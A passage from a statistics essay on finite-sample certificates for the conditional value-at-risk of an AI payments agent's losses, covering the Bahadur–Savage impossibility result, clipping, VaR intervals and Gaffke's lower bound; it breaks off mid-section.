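*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method meant to be less conservative than bands while keeping a finite-sample guarantee. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n+1 bins, and the method considers how many of m future test losses will fall into each bin. Before any data are drawn, every possible set of counts has the same probability, m! n!/(m+n)!, whatever the loss distribution.

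For each set of counts, the method moves every test loss up to the top edge of its bin and calculates the CVaR of the result. The bound is the value that this CVaR stays within for a fraction 1−δ of all sets of counts. When there are too many sets to list, the method draws some at random. The highest bin starts at the largest calibration loss and has no observed upper edge, so its upper edge is set to X(n+1) = U, the assumed maximum loss. If U were infinite, any test loss in that bin would make the CVaR infinite.

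With 1,000 calibration losses and a very large test set, the share of test losses in the highest bin exceeds 0.3% in 5% of the possible sets of counts. The ceiling would therefore add about $120,000 to the payments agent's bound, the same amount as with the best possible band. The method lowers other parts of the bound by considering all the bins together instead of requiring a separate height to hold at each sorted loss.

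Shi and colleagues tested it on finding polyps in medical images, recognising objects in photographs and labelling emotions in text. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 200 calibration points and 500 test points per run. The loss was the fraction of true labels or polyp pixels that the system missed, so U = 1. The target was a CVaR of at most 0.4 over the worst 20% of cases, with 90% confidence.

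| Share of runs that met the target | Polyps | Objects | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Berk–Jones band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L-statistic | 84.4% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Occupancy method | 93.5% | 95.9% | 92.5% |

The truncated Berk–Jones band was very cautious. Its realised CVaR differed from the target of 0.4 by 0.32 to 0.34 on average, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for the occupancy method. In object recognition, the band needed an average of 6.8 labels per image, compared with 3.3 for the occupancy method.

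Much of the shortfall comes from how Shi and colleagues scored the L-statistic method, although they conclude from the 84% that it fails with small calibration sets. They counted a run as a success if the CVaR of its 500 test losses was at most 0.4, but Chen and colleagues designed the method to control the CVaR of the whole loss distribution. The CVaR of 500 losses varies around the distribution's CVaR, and the L-statistic margin doesn't account for this variation.

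For 90% confidence, the L-statistic adds a margin of 1.28 standard errors, based on the 200 calibration losses. The difference between the calibration and test results has a standard error √(1 + 200/500) = 1.18 times as large, so the margin covers only 1.08 of these larger standard errors. If both results are approximately normal, a method whose bound held for the whole distribution exactly 90% of the time would pass this test in about 86% of runs. By this rough calculation, the method's real shortfall is perhaps two percentage points. One possible cause is that the fraction of missed labels takes only a few values, while Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes a continuous loss.

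Shi and colleagues state the occupancy method's guarantee for the CVaR of the whole loss distribution, but their proof bounds the CVaR of the test set. They also treat all sets of counts as equally likely after the calibration losses are known, which is incorrect. For example, if there is one calibration loss and it happens to be the 90% quantile, about 450 of 500 test losses will fall below it, and an even split is very unlikely. The counts are uniform only on average over calibration samples, while the bound changes with the sample. The method met its target in all three experiments, but the published proof does not establish that it will do so for every loss distribution between 0 and U.

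## Could a cleverer method do without the maximum?

All the methods above assume a maximum loss. For the mean, Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no better method can do without one. Their argument adapts to CVaR in a few lines, and the proof shows which facts about the losses would help a developer and which would not.

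### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

The theorem applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions, which Catherine Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates:

1. Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
2. For every real number m, some distribution in the class has mean m.
3. Mixing two distributions from the class, in any proportions, gives another distribution in the class.

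Suppose a confidence set for the mean contains the true mean with probability at least 1−δ for every distribution in the class. Bahadur and Savage proved that the set must then contain each real number with probability at least 1−δ, whichever distribution the data come from. With δ = 0.05, the set would have to contain $1 trillion at least 95% of the time, even for data that always lie between $0 and $40. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the expected length of such a set is infinite.

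If an interval for the mean is certain to be finite for even one distribution in the class, its guaranteed coverage is zero, meaning that some distributions in the class make it miss the true mean almost every time. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, add that this holds even if the averages of X², X³ and every higher power are finite for every distribution in the class.

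Hypothesis tests fail in the same way. If a test of whether the mean is zero gives false alarms at most 5% of the time, it also detects a non-zero mean at most 5% of the time, however far the mean is from zero. Bahadur and Savage also showed that a sample cannot put an upper limit on the expected error of any estimate of the mean.

The theorem does not directly cover non-negative losses. They cannot have a negative mean, so they fail the second condition. Non-negativity does make some inference possible, which is why *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) relies on it. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative loss with a small mean is rarely large, so a high sample average is evidence against a small mean. But an upper bound requires evidence against a large mean, which a low sample average does not provide.

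### Adding a rare, enormous loss

Let U be any rule, possibly randomized, that computes a CVaR certificate from n losses, and suppose it is valid for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Let P be any distribution in this class, such as the mild distribution, in which the payments agent never loses more than $40. Let Q be the same as P, except that with probability ε, no larger than 1−β, the loss is replaced with a huge loss M.

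**CVaR is large under Q.** The CVaR of Q is the average loss over the worst 1−β of outcomes, so it is at least the average over any group of outcomes with total probability 1−β. One such group contains all the losses of M, which have probability ε. The group's other losses are at least zero, so its average is at least εM/(1−β), and so is the CVaR of Q.

**A sample from Q often looks like a sample from P.** With probability (1−ε)ⁿ, none of the n losses comes from the contamination. The sample then has exactly the same distribution as one from P. For any number c, therefore,

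P(U < c under Q) ≥ (1−ε)ⁿ × P(U < c under P).

**U has to be valid for both.** Set c = εM/(1−β). Since the CVaR of Q is at least c, any U below c is too low for Q, and this can happen with probability at most δ. Dividing by (1−ε)ⁿ gives

P(U < εM/(1−β) under P) ≤ δ/(1−ε)ⁿ.

If c stays fixed while the contamination becomes rarer and the loss larger, with ε shrinking towards zero and M = c(1−β)/ε, the right-hand side falls towards δ. So U is below c with probability at most δ under P. This holds for every c, however large, so U is infinite with probability at least 1−δ, whatever P is.

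With β = 0, CVaR is the mean, so the same proof covers the mean of a non-negative loss. Requiring smooth distributions would not remove the need for a maximum, because the losses of exactly M could be spread over a narrow range around M.

The table below uses c = $1 million for the payments agent. Each row gives a contaminated version of the mild distribution with a CVaR of at least $1 million. The last column gives the resulting limit on how often a valid U can be below $1 million for the *uncontaminated* agent.

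| Contaminated share ε | Loss M | Chance that 1,000 tasks include no M | Limit on the chance that U is below $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | 36.8% | 13.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | 90.5% | 5.53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 billion | 99.0% | 5.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 billion | 99.9% | 5.005% |

A valid rule must satisfy all four limits at once. So for an agent whose true CVaR is $40, it must report at least $1 million in about 95% of samples, and the same holds for $1 billion or any other figure.

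A developer could do just as well without testing the agent, by flipping a coin that lands heads 95% of the time and reporting infinity on heads and $0 on tails. The report is too low at most 5% of the time for any agent, so it is a valid certificate, and no valid rule gives a finite answer more than 5% of the time.

A developer who dismisses a $50 billion loss by a payments agent as far-fetched is using knowledge that the 1,000 test results did not supply, such as a limit on the account balance. That limit is a ceiling B, and it blocks the last step of the proof because M cannot exceed B, so εM/(1−β) shrinks to zero as ε does.

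### The same contamination and the quantile

Below M, the distribution function of Q is (1−ε)F(x), where F is the distribution function of P. It reaches β when F reaches β/(1−ε), so if ε is less than 1−β and M is large enough, the β-quantile of Q is the quantile of P at level β/(1−ε). Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, use the same formula to study how sensitive a quantile is to one extra observation.

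With ε equal to one in 100,000, the level moves from 95% to 95.00095%. The formula does not contain M, so it makes no difference whether the contaminated tasks cost $5,000 or $5 billion. In the mild distribution, the 95% quantile is $40 before and after contamination.

Repeating the CVaR argument for a quantile certificate shows only that, with probability at least 1−δ, the certificate must be at least as large as the quantiles at levels just above β. This requirement is mild, because those quantiles are usually almost the same as the β-quantile. They can differ if the distribution function is flat at exactly β, for example when β is 95% and an agent loses nothing on exactly 95% of tasks and $40 on the other 5%. The 95% quantile is then $0, but the quantile at every higher level is $40, so with δ = 5% a valid certificate must be at least $40 in at least 95% of samples. The 962nd smallest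 of 1,000 sampled losses meets this requirement, since it is below $40 only if at least 962 tasks cost nothing, which has probability 4.33%.

Contamination can raise the quantile to M if ε is more than 1−β, but a large test sample would almost certainly reveal contamination that common. If more than 5% of tasks have a loss of M, the chance that 1,000 test tasks include none of them is less than 10⁻²². With the 58 tasks that were too few for a finite bound, that chance can be as high as 5.1%.

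### How far a small change in probability can move each measure

The *total variation distance* measures how easily two distributions can be told apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. This distance is at most ε between P and its contaminated version Q, and at most nε between samples of n losses from them. When ε is much smaller than 1/n, a rule based on the sample therefore behaves almost identically under both distributions. A certificate that is valid for Q then has to be high enough for Q even when the losses come from P.

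So whether a risk measure can be certified depends on how large it can get among distributions very close to P. CVaR has no upper limit there, since a tiny probability can carry an arbitrarily large loss. A small enough change in probability shifts a quantile's level only slightly. A known ceiling B on losses limits CVaR too, because moving a probability of ε can then change it by at most εB/(1−β). With a ceiling of $2 million, moving one task in 100,000 changes the agent's 95% CVaR by at most $400.

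*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) finds the same explanation behind many separate impossibility results. It traces one general version to a 1955 theorem by Charles Kraft, who credited it to Lucien Le Cam. Suppose a statistician wants to tell one set of distributions from another, with a better-than-chance guarantee for every member of both sets. Such a test exists if and only if the two sets remain a positive total variation distance apart after each is expanded to include all mixtures of its members. This condition depends only on the distributions, so when it fails, no test can provide the guarantee, however clever. Bertanha and Moreira also note that David Donoho, in 1988, found valid *lower* bounds in some cases where no bounded interval exists. Lower bounds on CVaR are also possible, because contamination with a huge loss can only raise CVaR.

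Cont and colleagues reached a closely related result about estimates. They call an estimator robust if a small change in the loss distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, for all large enough samples. For measures that average quantiles, they show that robustness depends on how the quantiles are weighted. A sample quantile is robust wherever the true quantile is unique. The VaR interval is robust because it puts no weight on the very highest quantiles. The average of the worst losses in a sample, which is the usual estimate of CVaR, is not robust at any distribution with a finite mean.

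They also found that this conflicts with coherence, one of the main reasons for preferring CVaR. Within this family, a measure is coherent only if its weights never decrease towards the worst losses. Every coherent measure in the family therefore has the same problem as CVaR, because it cannot ignore the very worst losses.

Cont and colleagues give an example with 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio, supplied by Société Générale. The 99% quantile was $8.887 million, and the 99% CVaR was slightly higher at $9.291 million. They then added a single observation and varied its size. The change in the quantile stayed bounded, while CVaR rose linearly with the added loss. By their formula, one extra loss of $20 million would raise CVaR by about $1.1 million, or 12%, and one of $20 billion would raise it by about $2 billion. Estimating CVaR from a fitted normal distribution makes it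 even more sensitive, because the estimate then responds to the square of the added loss.

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object that this classical notion of robustness is unsuitable for measuring risk. They propose treating robustness as a matter of degree, with an index that reflects its trade-off with sensitivity. The objection seems fair, since people choose CVaR because it reacts to rare, large losses. But it does not help with certificates, because the contamination proof does not use any definition of robustness.

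### Knowing that a limit exists

To get a finite certificate, a developer needs a specific upper bound B on the loss. Every real loss has some maximum, since a payments agent, for example, cannot lose more money than there is in the world, but knowing only that a maximum exists is not enough. In the contamination proof, if P has a maximum of $40, then Q has a maximum of M, which is also finite. The proof therefore also holds for the class of all distributions with *some* maximum.

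The same is true of variance. Contamination with a loss of M leaves the variance finite, so assuming only a finite variance excludes none of the distributions in the proof. The version of Q with a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $5 billion has a standard deviation of about $16 million. But in 99% of samples of 1,000 tasks, the developer would see only losses of $0 and $40 and estimate a standard deviation of about $12. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, a set of notes on the theorem, makes the same point for classes in which infinitely many moments are finite.

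A known limit on the variance is different, because it restricts M for each ε. Wang and Ramdas (2022) build their intervals on such a limit in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, and they describe a known moment bound as a minimal requirement for any inference about the mean.

### Estimating the limit from the data

A developer who doesn't know B can't reliably estimate it from the largest test loss, even by multiplying that loss by 100 and using the result as the ceiling in one of the earlier methods. In the 37% of samples from the severe distribution that miss the $2 million loss, the largest loss is $40, so the estimated ceiling would be $4,000.

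No other formula would be safe for all distributions. Bahadur and Savage's argument also shows that the top of a distribution's range is "uncontrollable" from above, as Chen explains, meaning that no finite number computed from a sample can exceed the true maximum with any guaranteed probability above zero.

Contamination explains this as well. Let S be any rule for estimating the maximum, and choose M so large that S is below M in nearly all samples from P. Then add losses of M to P, so rarely that a sample almost never includes one. The maximum is now M, but S is still below it in nearly all samples.

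The largest of 1,000 losses bounds only the 99.7% quantile, so treating it as the maximum possible loss means assuming that the remaining 0.3% of tasks have no larger losses.

The variance also can't be controlled without a maximum. Many published methods can estimate it because they already have one. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* describes an example, Morgane Austern and Lester Mackey's 2022 intervals for bounded data, which use a confidence interval for the unknown variance.

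An inequality quoted by Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, shows what the ceiling does in such a method. The empirical Bernstein bound for the mean of losses between 0 and 1 is

sample average + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the sample. If all the losses are equal, σ̂ is zero and the middle term disappears. The last term remains, and for losses between 0 and B it is multiplied by B. With 1,000 losses, δ = 0.05 and a ceiling of $2 million, it adds about $17,000 to the bound, even if every test task cost nothing. Without a known B, the developer could not calculate that term.

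### Relying on the central limit theorem or the bootstrap

Most analysts would use a standard approximation to bound the mean. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent losses is approximately normal if their variance is finite and positive, so the sample average plus 1.645 standard errors should be too low about 5% of the time. The *bootstrap* instead estimates the sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed losses. Neither method requires an upper limit on losses, and both are supported by theorems.

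Like Acerbi and Tasche's convergence theorem for CVaR, these theorems hold for one distribution at a time. The failure rate approaches 5% as n grows, but no single n is large enough for every distribution.

*Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* demonstrates this with the t-test, a standard test of whether a mean is zero. A bet that pays p dollars with probability 1−p and loses 1−p dollars with probability p has an average payoff of exactly zero. If p is about 0.0001, then 1,000 bets are all wins about 90% of the time. When that happens, every payoff is the same positive amount, so the estimated standard error is zero and the test rejects a mean of zero in favor of a positive one. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time therefore gives one about 90% of the time. With a million bets, this p would no longer cause the problem, but a p of about 0.0000001 would.

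The mean loss in the severe distribution is about $2,004, but both approximations give a bound of around $4 or $5 whenever a sample contains no $2 million loss. The chance of drawing such a sample stays above 5% until n reaches 2,995. If the $2 million losses were a thousand times rarer, it would take about 3 million tasks to bring that chance down to 5%. The developer cannot look up the right n, because it depends on how rare these losses are, and the sample may not contain any.

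A known maximum does not fix these methods either if their formulas ignore it. Romano and Wolf consider losses between 0 and 1 that are 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise. A sample is then very likely to be all zeros. Every bootstrap sample drawn from it is all zeros too, so the method gives a mean of exactly zero, although the true mean is positive. For any given n, the chance of this error approaches 100% as losses of 1 become rarer. Refined versions of the bootstrap converge faster for each fixed distribution, but their guaranteed coverage is still zero. The L-statistic bound for CVaR has the same weakness.

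The approximations can still be useful. Bates and colleagues give an asymptotic bound, labeled as such, for settings where they have no finite-sample one. It may well be accurate when there are thousands of losses in the tail and no sign of rare extremes. But a developer who relies on it assumes that 1,000 tasks are enough for this particular agent, which is an assumption about the agent's largest losses.

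The intervals in *Can we have it all?* (2025) are valid at every sample size and also match the usual normal intervals as n grows. They depend on restricting the moments of the distribution, which the paper describes as necessary to avoid Bahadur and Savage's result.

### Collecting more data

The proof works for any n, so a larger fixed sample does not change the conclusion. The contamination just has to be rarer and M larger. With a billion test tasks, a loss that occurs once in 100 billion tasks would be missing from 99% of samples, and a large enough M would still raise CVaR to any chosen value.

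A more flexible plan is to keep testing until the results look safe. The developer might stop after 10,000 tasks in a row with no loss above $40, and test for longer if a large loss turns up. Bahadur and Savage allowed for this by letting the statistician decide after each observation whether to continue, even at random, provided that sampling is certain to stop eventually.

The contamination proof needs only a small change. Because testing under P is certain to stop, there is some number N of tasks by which it has stopped with probability at least 1−η, where η is as small as we like. Applying the earlier argument to the samples that stop by then gives

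P(U < c under P) ≤ δ/(1−ε)ᴺ + η.

If we let ε shrink first and then η, the right-hand side again falls to δ, so the certificate is infinite with probability at least 1−δ, as it was with a fixed number of tasks.

Wang and Ramdas study a related problem, in which an analyst checks the results after every observation and may stop at any time. Ordinary confidence intervals can lose their guarantee under such monitoring. Wang and Ramdas construct a sequence of intervals that, with probability at least 1−δ, all contain the true mean, so the guarantee holds whenever the analyst stops. The analyst must still supply an upper bound on the variance before the first observation.

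## What does truncating the losses certify?

No amount of testing gives a finite certificate for the CVaR of a loss with no known ceiling. A developer can still certify a related quantity that limits or removes the influence of the largest losses. People use the word *truncation* for two different ways of doing this. Clipping replaces each loss X with min(X, T), for a threshold T fixed in advance, so a $2 million loss counts as a loss of T. A VaR interval leaves the losses as they are but averages their quantiles only up to some level below 1, so a rare $2 million loss may not count at all. (Some methods also truncate losses in order to estimate the *unclipped* CVaR, as in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020), but for heavy tails they assume a bound on a moment.)

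### Clipping and the gap it leaves

Suppose the developer of the payments agent can cover losses of up to $10,000 per task from a reserve fund, and so sets T = $10,000 before running any tests. The clipped loss cannot exceed T whatever the agent does, so any method that needs B can use T instead.

The truncated Berk–Jones band places between 6% and 13% of the tail at the ceiling. This share added at least $120,000 to the certificate when the ceiling was $2 million, but it adds only $600 to $1,320 when T = $10,000. The test losses add less than $400, because none was above $400. The developer can therefore certify that the clipped CVaR is below $1,700.

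How far below the true CVaR is the clipped one? Clipping keeps the losses in order, so the clipped loss has the quantile min(F⁻¹(p), T) at level p. The shortfall at that level is (F⁻¹(p) − T)₊, and averaging it over the worst 1−β of outcomes gives

CVaR(X) − CVaR(min(X, T)) = 1/(1−β) × ∫ (F⁻¹(p) − T)₊ dp, with p running from β to 1.

If T is at or above the β-quantile, the shortfall is zero at every level below β, so starting the integral at 0 instead of β changes nothing. The integral is then the mean of (X−T)₊, and

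CVaR(X) − CVaR(min(X, T)) = E[(X−T)₊] / (1−β).

(If T is below the β-quantile, clipping turns the whole tail into T, and the clipped CVaR is simply T.)

In the severe distribution, where one task in a thousand loses $2 million, the clipped CVaR is $239.20. Clipping removes 0.001 × $1,990,000 / 0.05 = $39,800, so the unclipped CVaR is $40,039.20.

The numerator of the gap is the mean of an unbounded non-negative variable, so the contamination proof applies to it directly. No sample can give a finite upper bound on the gap that is valid for every loss distribution with a finite mean. Raising T shrinks the gap for any one such distribution, but no choice of T makes such a bound possible.

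### A power-law example

The gap depends on how heavy the tail is. Take a loss that is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Its 95% quantile is q = 20^(1/a). For a above 1, its 95% CVaR is q × a/(a−1). Clipping losses at T lowers the CVaR by 20 × T^(1−a)/(a−1). The table uses T = 100.

| Tail index a | 95% quantile | VaR interval, 0.95 to 0.99 | Clipped CVaR | True CVaR |
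|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 22.1 |
| 1.1 | 15.2 | 28.5 | 41.4 | 167.6 |
| 1.0 | 20.0 | 40.2 | 52.2 | infinite |
| 0.8 | 42.3 | 104.8 | 82.0 | infinite |

The clipped CVaR is 82% of the true value at a = 1.5, but only 25% at a = 1.1. When a is 1 or less, the true CVaR is infinite, but the clipped CVaR is still an ordinary finite number.

Raising the clipping threshold T helps much more when the tail is lighter. Clipping removes a share (q/T)^(a−1)/a of the CVaR. Reducing that share to 10% requires a T of about 330 when a is 1.5 and about 59 billion when a is 1.1.

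### Averaging only some of the quantiles

Certifying a VaR interval, such as the average of the quantiles from 95% to 99%, requires neither T nor B. Quantiles never decrease as the level rises, so this average is at most the 99% quantile. With 1,000 losses, the developer can use the 996th smallest as a certified upper bound on that quantile, which also bounds the average.

Splitting the interval in two gives a smaller upper bound. Quantiles between 95% and 97% are at most the 97% quantile, and those between 97% and 99% are at most the 99% quantile. If each bound is allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, the developer can use the 981st loss to bound the 97% quantile and the 997th to bound the 99% quantile. The average of these two losses is then a 95% certificate for the VaR interval, and it does not depend on the sizes of the three largest losses.

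The sample only has to be large enough to certify the highest quantile level. Certifying the 99% quantile with a 2.5% chance of failure takes 368 losses.

Snell and colleagues bound the quantiles at many levels at once with a Berk–Jones band truncated at both ends. They recommend VaR intervals when nobody knows exactly where the outliers start. They also point out that the band remains valid if an auditor later asks for a different measure, as long as that measure uses only the levels the band covers. CVaR uses levels outside that range, so if the auditor asks for it, the developer again needs an upper bound on the losses.

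### Choosing T before seeing the losses

Many methods guarantee a bound for only one threshold, so each threshold has its own 5% chance of a bound that is too low. A developer who tries ten thresholds and reports the most flattering result could be wrong up to half the time.

A confidence band avoids this problem. Whenever the band lies below the whole distribution function, it gives correct bounds on the clipped CVaR for every T at once, including one the developer picks afterwards.

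Even with a band, choosing T after seeing the losses can make the certificate worthless. If a sample from the severe distribution contains no $2 million loss, a developer could set T = $40, the largest loss in the sample, and report a clipped CVaR of at most $40. That bound holds for every agent, because losses clipped at $40 cannot average more than $40. Basing T on something outside the data, such as the size of a reserve fund, avoids this problem and lets the developer compare agents using the same T.

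### Why lower bounds need no maximum

Clipping can only lower a loss, so the clipped CVaR never exceeds the true CVaR. A 95% lower confidence bound on the clipped CVaR is therefore also a lower bound on the true CVaR, with at least 95% confidence. The same holds for a lower bound on a VaR interval that starts at β, because the interval leaves out the highest quantiles. These lower bounds don't require a ceiling on X and are valid even if the true CVaR is infinite.

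If losses have no known upper bound, data can refute a claim that CVaR is small but cannot confirm it. A few large losses in the sample are evidence of a high CVaR, but CVaR can still be high if the sample contains none.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry in other problems, such as counting the peaks in a density. A sample can show that there are at least three peaks, but not that there are only three, because another might be too small to detect. Donoho's general method starts with a set of distributions around the observed one that contains the true distribution with probability 1−δ. The lowest value of the quantity in that set is a valid lower bound. The highest value is likewise an upper bound, but for CVaR it is infinite unless losses are bounded above.

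*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds for two distributions whose distribution functions differ by at most ε. Its upper bound, like the one from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band, places a probability of ε at the top of the range of losses. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) also derives separate upper and lower bounds, each of which requires the loss to be bounded on only one side.

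The lower bound depends heavily on the choice of set. Suppose that 1,000 tasks from the severe distribution include one $2 million loss, about 99 losses of $40, and zeros. The DKW inequality gives a set of distributions with a margin of 3.9 percentage points. Some distribution in this set has no $2 million losses and a CVaR of $40, so the lower bound is only $40 even though the developer has seen a $2 million loss.

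### Gaffke's test

A better lower bound comes from a test for the mean of a non-negative variable, which Gaffke, in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean*, proposed about twenty years ago. To test whether the mean is at most m, the statistician takes these steps:

1. Add one loss of zero to the n observed losses.
2. Draw n+1 random weights that sum to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely.
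3. Calculate the probability, over the random weights alone, that the weighted average of the losses is at most m.
4. Reject the claim if this probability is at most δ.

The lower confidence bound on the mean is the value that the weighted average falls below with probability δ. If there is a single loss of $2,000, for example, its weight is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the bound at δ = 0.05 is 5% of $2,000, or $100. Markov's inequality gives the same bound.

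The added zero has the same purpose as B in conformal risk control. But for a lower bound, the most cautious value for the unseen loss is the smallest possible one, which is known to be zero.

Gaffke conjectured that the test gives a false alarm with probability at most δ at every sample size. Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved the conjecture for independent losses in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*.

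### From the mean to CVaR

CVaR at level β is the minimum over t of t + E[(X−t)₊]/(1−β), where the excess (X−t)₊ is non-negative. For each t, the developer can replace the mean excess in this formula with Gaffke's lower bound on it. The smallest resulting value over all t is a lower confidence bound on CVaR.

Searching over t needs no correction here. The minimum form equals CVaR at t = q, the β-quantile, which is fixed even though the developer does not know it. L(q) exceeds CVaR with probability at most δ. The smallest L(t) is never above L(q), so it also exceeds CVaR with probability at most δ.

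For the sample with one $2 million loss, the smallest value occurs at t = $40. Only the $2 million loss exceeds $40, by $1,999,960. The 5% quantile of the weight on it is about 0.0000513, so the bound on the mean excess is $102.58. Dividing by 0.05 and adding $40 gives about $2,090. With two $2 million losses, the bound is about $14,300.

Both are far below the true CVaR of $40,039, but they can still refute a false claim. If a vendor claimed that the agent's CVaR was at most $1,000, a single $2 million loss among 1,000 tasks would refute the claim with 95% confidence. At least one such loss appears in 63% of samples. In the other 37%, the lower bound is $40, which is too low to refute the claim.

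*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* shows how much data is needed to refute a claim about the mean. The amount depends on the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the true distribution and the nearest one that would make the claim true. If this distance is much smaller than 1/n, where n is the sample size, no valid test does noticeably better than chance. If it is much larger, some tests almost always refute the claim. For a claim that the severe distribution has a mean of at most $10, the squared distance is on the order of one in a thousand, about the same as the frequency of the $2 million losses. The developer therefore needs at least on the order of a thousand tasks, enough to have a fair chance of seeing one of those losses.

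Several papers from 2026 examine whether a better test than Gaffke's exists. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the p-value from Gaffke's test is never larger than that of a rival test, the nonparametric likelihood ratio. A smaller p-value makes it easier to refute a claim. The paper also gives a valid rule that is never worse than Gaffke's and sometimes better. With more than two losses, though, the rule improves on Gaffke's only when all but at most two of the losses exactly equal the claimed mean, so the improvement has little practical use.

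*On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves that no valid lower bound can beat Gaffke's if it ranks samples in the same order. A bound that ranks them differently may be higher for some samples and lower for others. For losses that take a known, finite set of values, *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* (Learned-Miller and Bissias, 2026) shows that no lower bound is the best for every sample once there are at least two losses. Taking the highest of several bounds generally loses the guarantee, so a developer has to choose the method in advance, just like T. But *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* proves that a statistician may use the smaller p-value from the likelihood ratio test and a generalised binomial test without any correction.

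The guarantees of Gaffke's test are proven only for independent losses. The likelihood ratio and the generalised binomial test also allow some dependence, as long as the expected value of each loss, given all the others, does not exceed the claimed mean.

### Reporting two numbers

A useful report for the payments agent would include an upper bound on the clipped CVaR and an upper bound on the probability that a loss exceeds T. The developer can give each bound a 2.5% chance of failure, so that both hold with at least 95% confidence.

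None of the 1,000 test losses exceeded $10,000, so the binomial calculation bounds P(X > $10,000) at 0.37%, or about one task in 270.

The developer can also use Gaffke's method to get an upper bound on the clipped CVaR. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) gives the upper bound on a mean by adding a loss at the largest possible value instead of at zero. Suppose the developer chose t = $40 beforehand from a pilot run. An upper bound needs a fixed t, because searching for the lowest bound could select one that is too low. The clipped excess over $40 is between $0 and $9,960, and 38 test losses exceed $40, none by more than $360. The resulting upper bound on the clipped CVaR is at most about $1,050.

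Abraham compared Gaffke's two-sided interval with eight others for losses that could be 0, ½ or 1. With 30 observations, the average width of Gaffke's interval was 0.268, compared with 0.470 for Hoeffding's inequality. The usual Student's t interval was slightly narrower, at 0.251, but for some distributions it contained the true mean only 31% of the time, while Gaffke's contained it at least 95% of the time.

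The two-number report would be: "With 95% confidence, the 95% CVaR is at most $1,050 when each loss counts for no more than $10,000, and at most 0.37% of tasks lose more than $10,000." It leaves out how much those tasks lose. If 0.37% of tasks lost $2 million each, they would add about $147,000 to CVaR. If they lost $2 billion each, they would add about $147 million, and the report could be the same.

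Readers who know a ceiling can fill this in themselves. A loss above T exceeds it by at most B − T, so the true CVaR is at most

$1,050 + 0.0037 × (B − $10,000) / 0.05.

An operator who limits every payment to $100,000, and whose losses cannot exceed the payment, gets a bound of about $7,700. With a limit of $2 million, the bound is about $148,000. A method designed for the $2 million limit could achieve a somewhat lower bound, but here the developer did not have to choose B for everyone.

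### For and against leaving out the top

Sometimes the clipped loss is the loss that matters. If an insurer's policy covers at most $10,000 per task, the insurer pays min(X, $10,000), so the clipped CVaR describes its risk exactly. A developer who would go bankrupt after losing T might make the same argument, but with less justification, because customers bear the rest of the loss. A severity score with a top mark also clips harm, even if there is no reason to treat all harms above that mark as equal.

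Cont and colleagues showed that VaR intervals are robust, meaning that a small error in the data cannot change them much, so a corrupted log entry for one task has little effect. But this robustness can also hide real catastrophes. Suppose the payments agent loses nothing on 90% of tasks, $40 on 9.1% and $2 million on 0.9%. Its VaR interval from 95% to 99% is $40, which does not reflect the $2 million losses at all. Its clipped CVaR is $1,832.80, which reflects how often those losses happen, and its true CVaR is $360,032.80.

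Averaging only some of the quantiles also loses one of the main advantages of CVaR, which is that the CVaR of a combined loss is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. Suppose two services each lose $100 on 0.8% of days, never on the same day. The VaR interval from 95% to 99% is zero for each service. Together they lose $100 on 1.6% of days, and the VaR interval for their combined loss is $15.

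Clipped CVaR keeps this advantage for non-negative losses, because min(X+Y, T) is never more than min(X, T) + min(Y, T). It is still not a coherent risk measure, because doubling every loss does not always double the clipped CVaR.

A developer who tunes an agent to lower its clipped CVaR may make it more dangerous. In the severe distribution, 0.1% of tasks cause a $2 million loss. Suppose a new setting replaces some of these with $40 losses, reducing the share of tasks with large losses to 0.09%, but raises each remaining large loss to $2 billion. The clipped CVaR falls from $239 to $219, while the true CVaR rises from about $40,000 to $36 million.

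## How much does an assumed maximum cost, and where can it come from?

A developer can certify the CVaR of the unclipped loss by assuming a maximum loss B. The choice of B affects the certificate even if the payments agent completes all 1,000 test tasks without losing any money. With that result, the developer can certify a 95% quantile of $0, however large B is. But the lowest CVaR the developer can certify is about 6% of B, or about $60,000 if B is $1 million.

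### The lowest certificate after a perfect test

Take any deterministic rule that gives a valid CVaR certificate for all losses between 0 and B. Let u be its certificate when all n test losses are zero.

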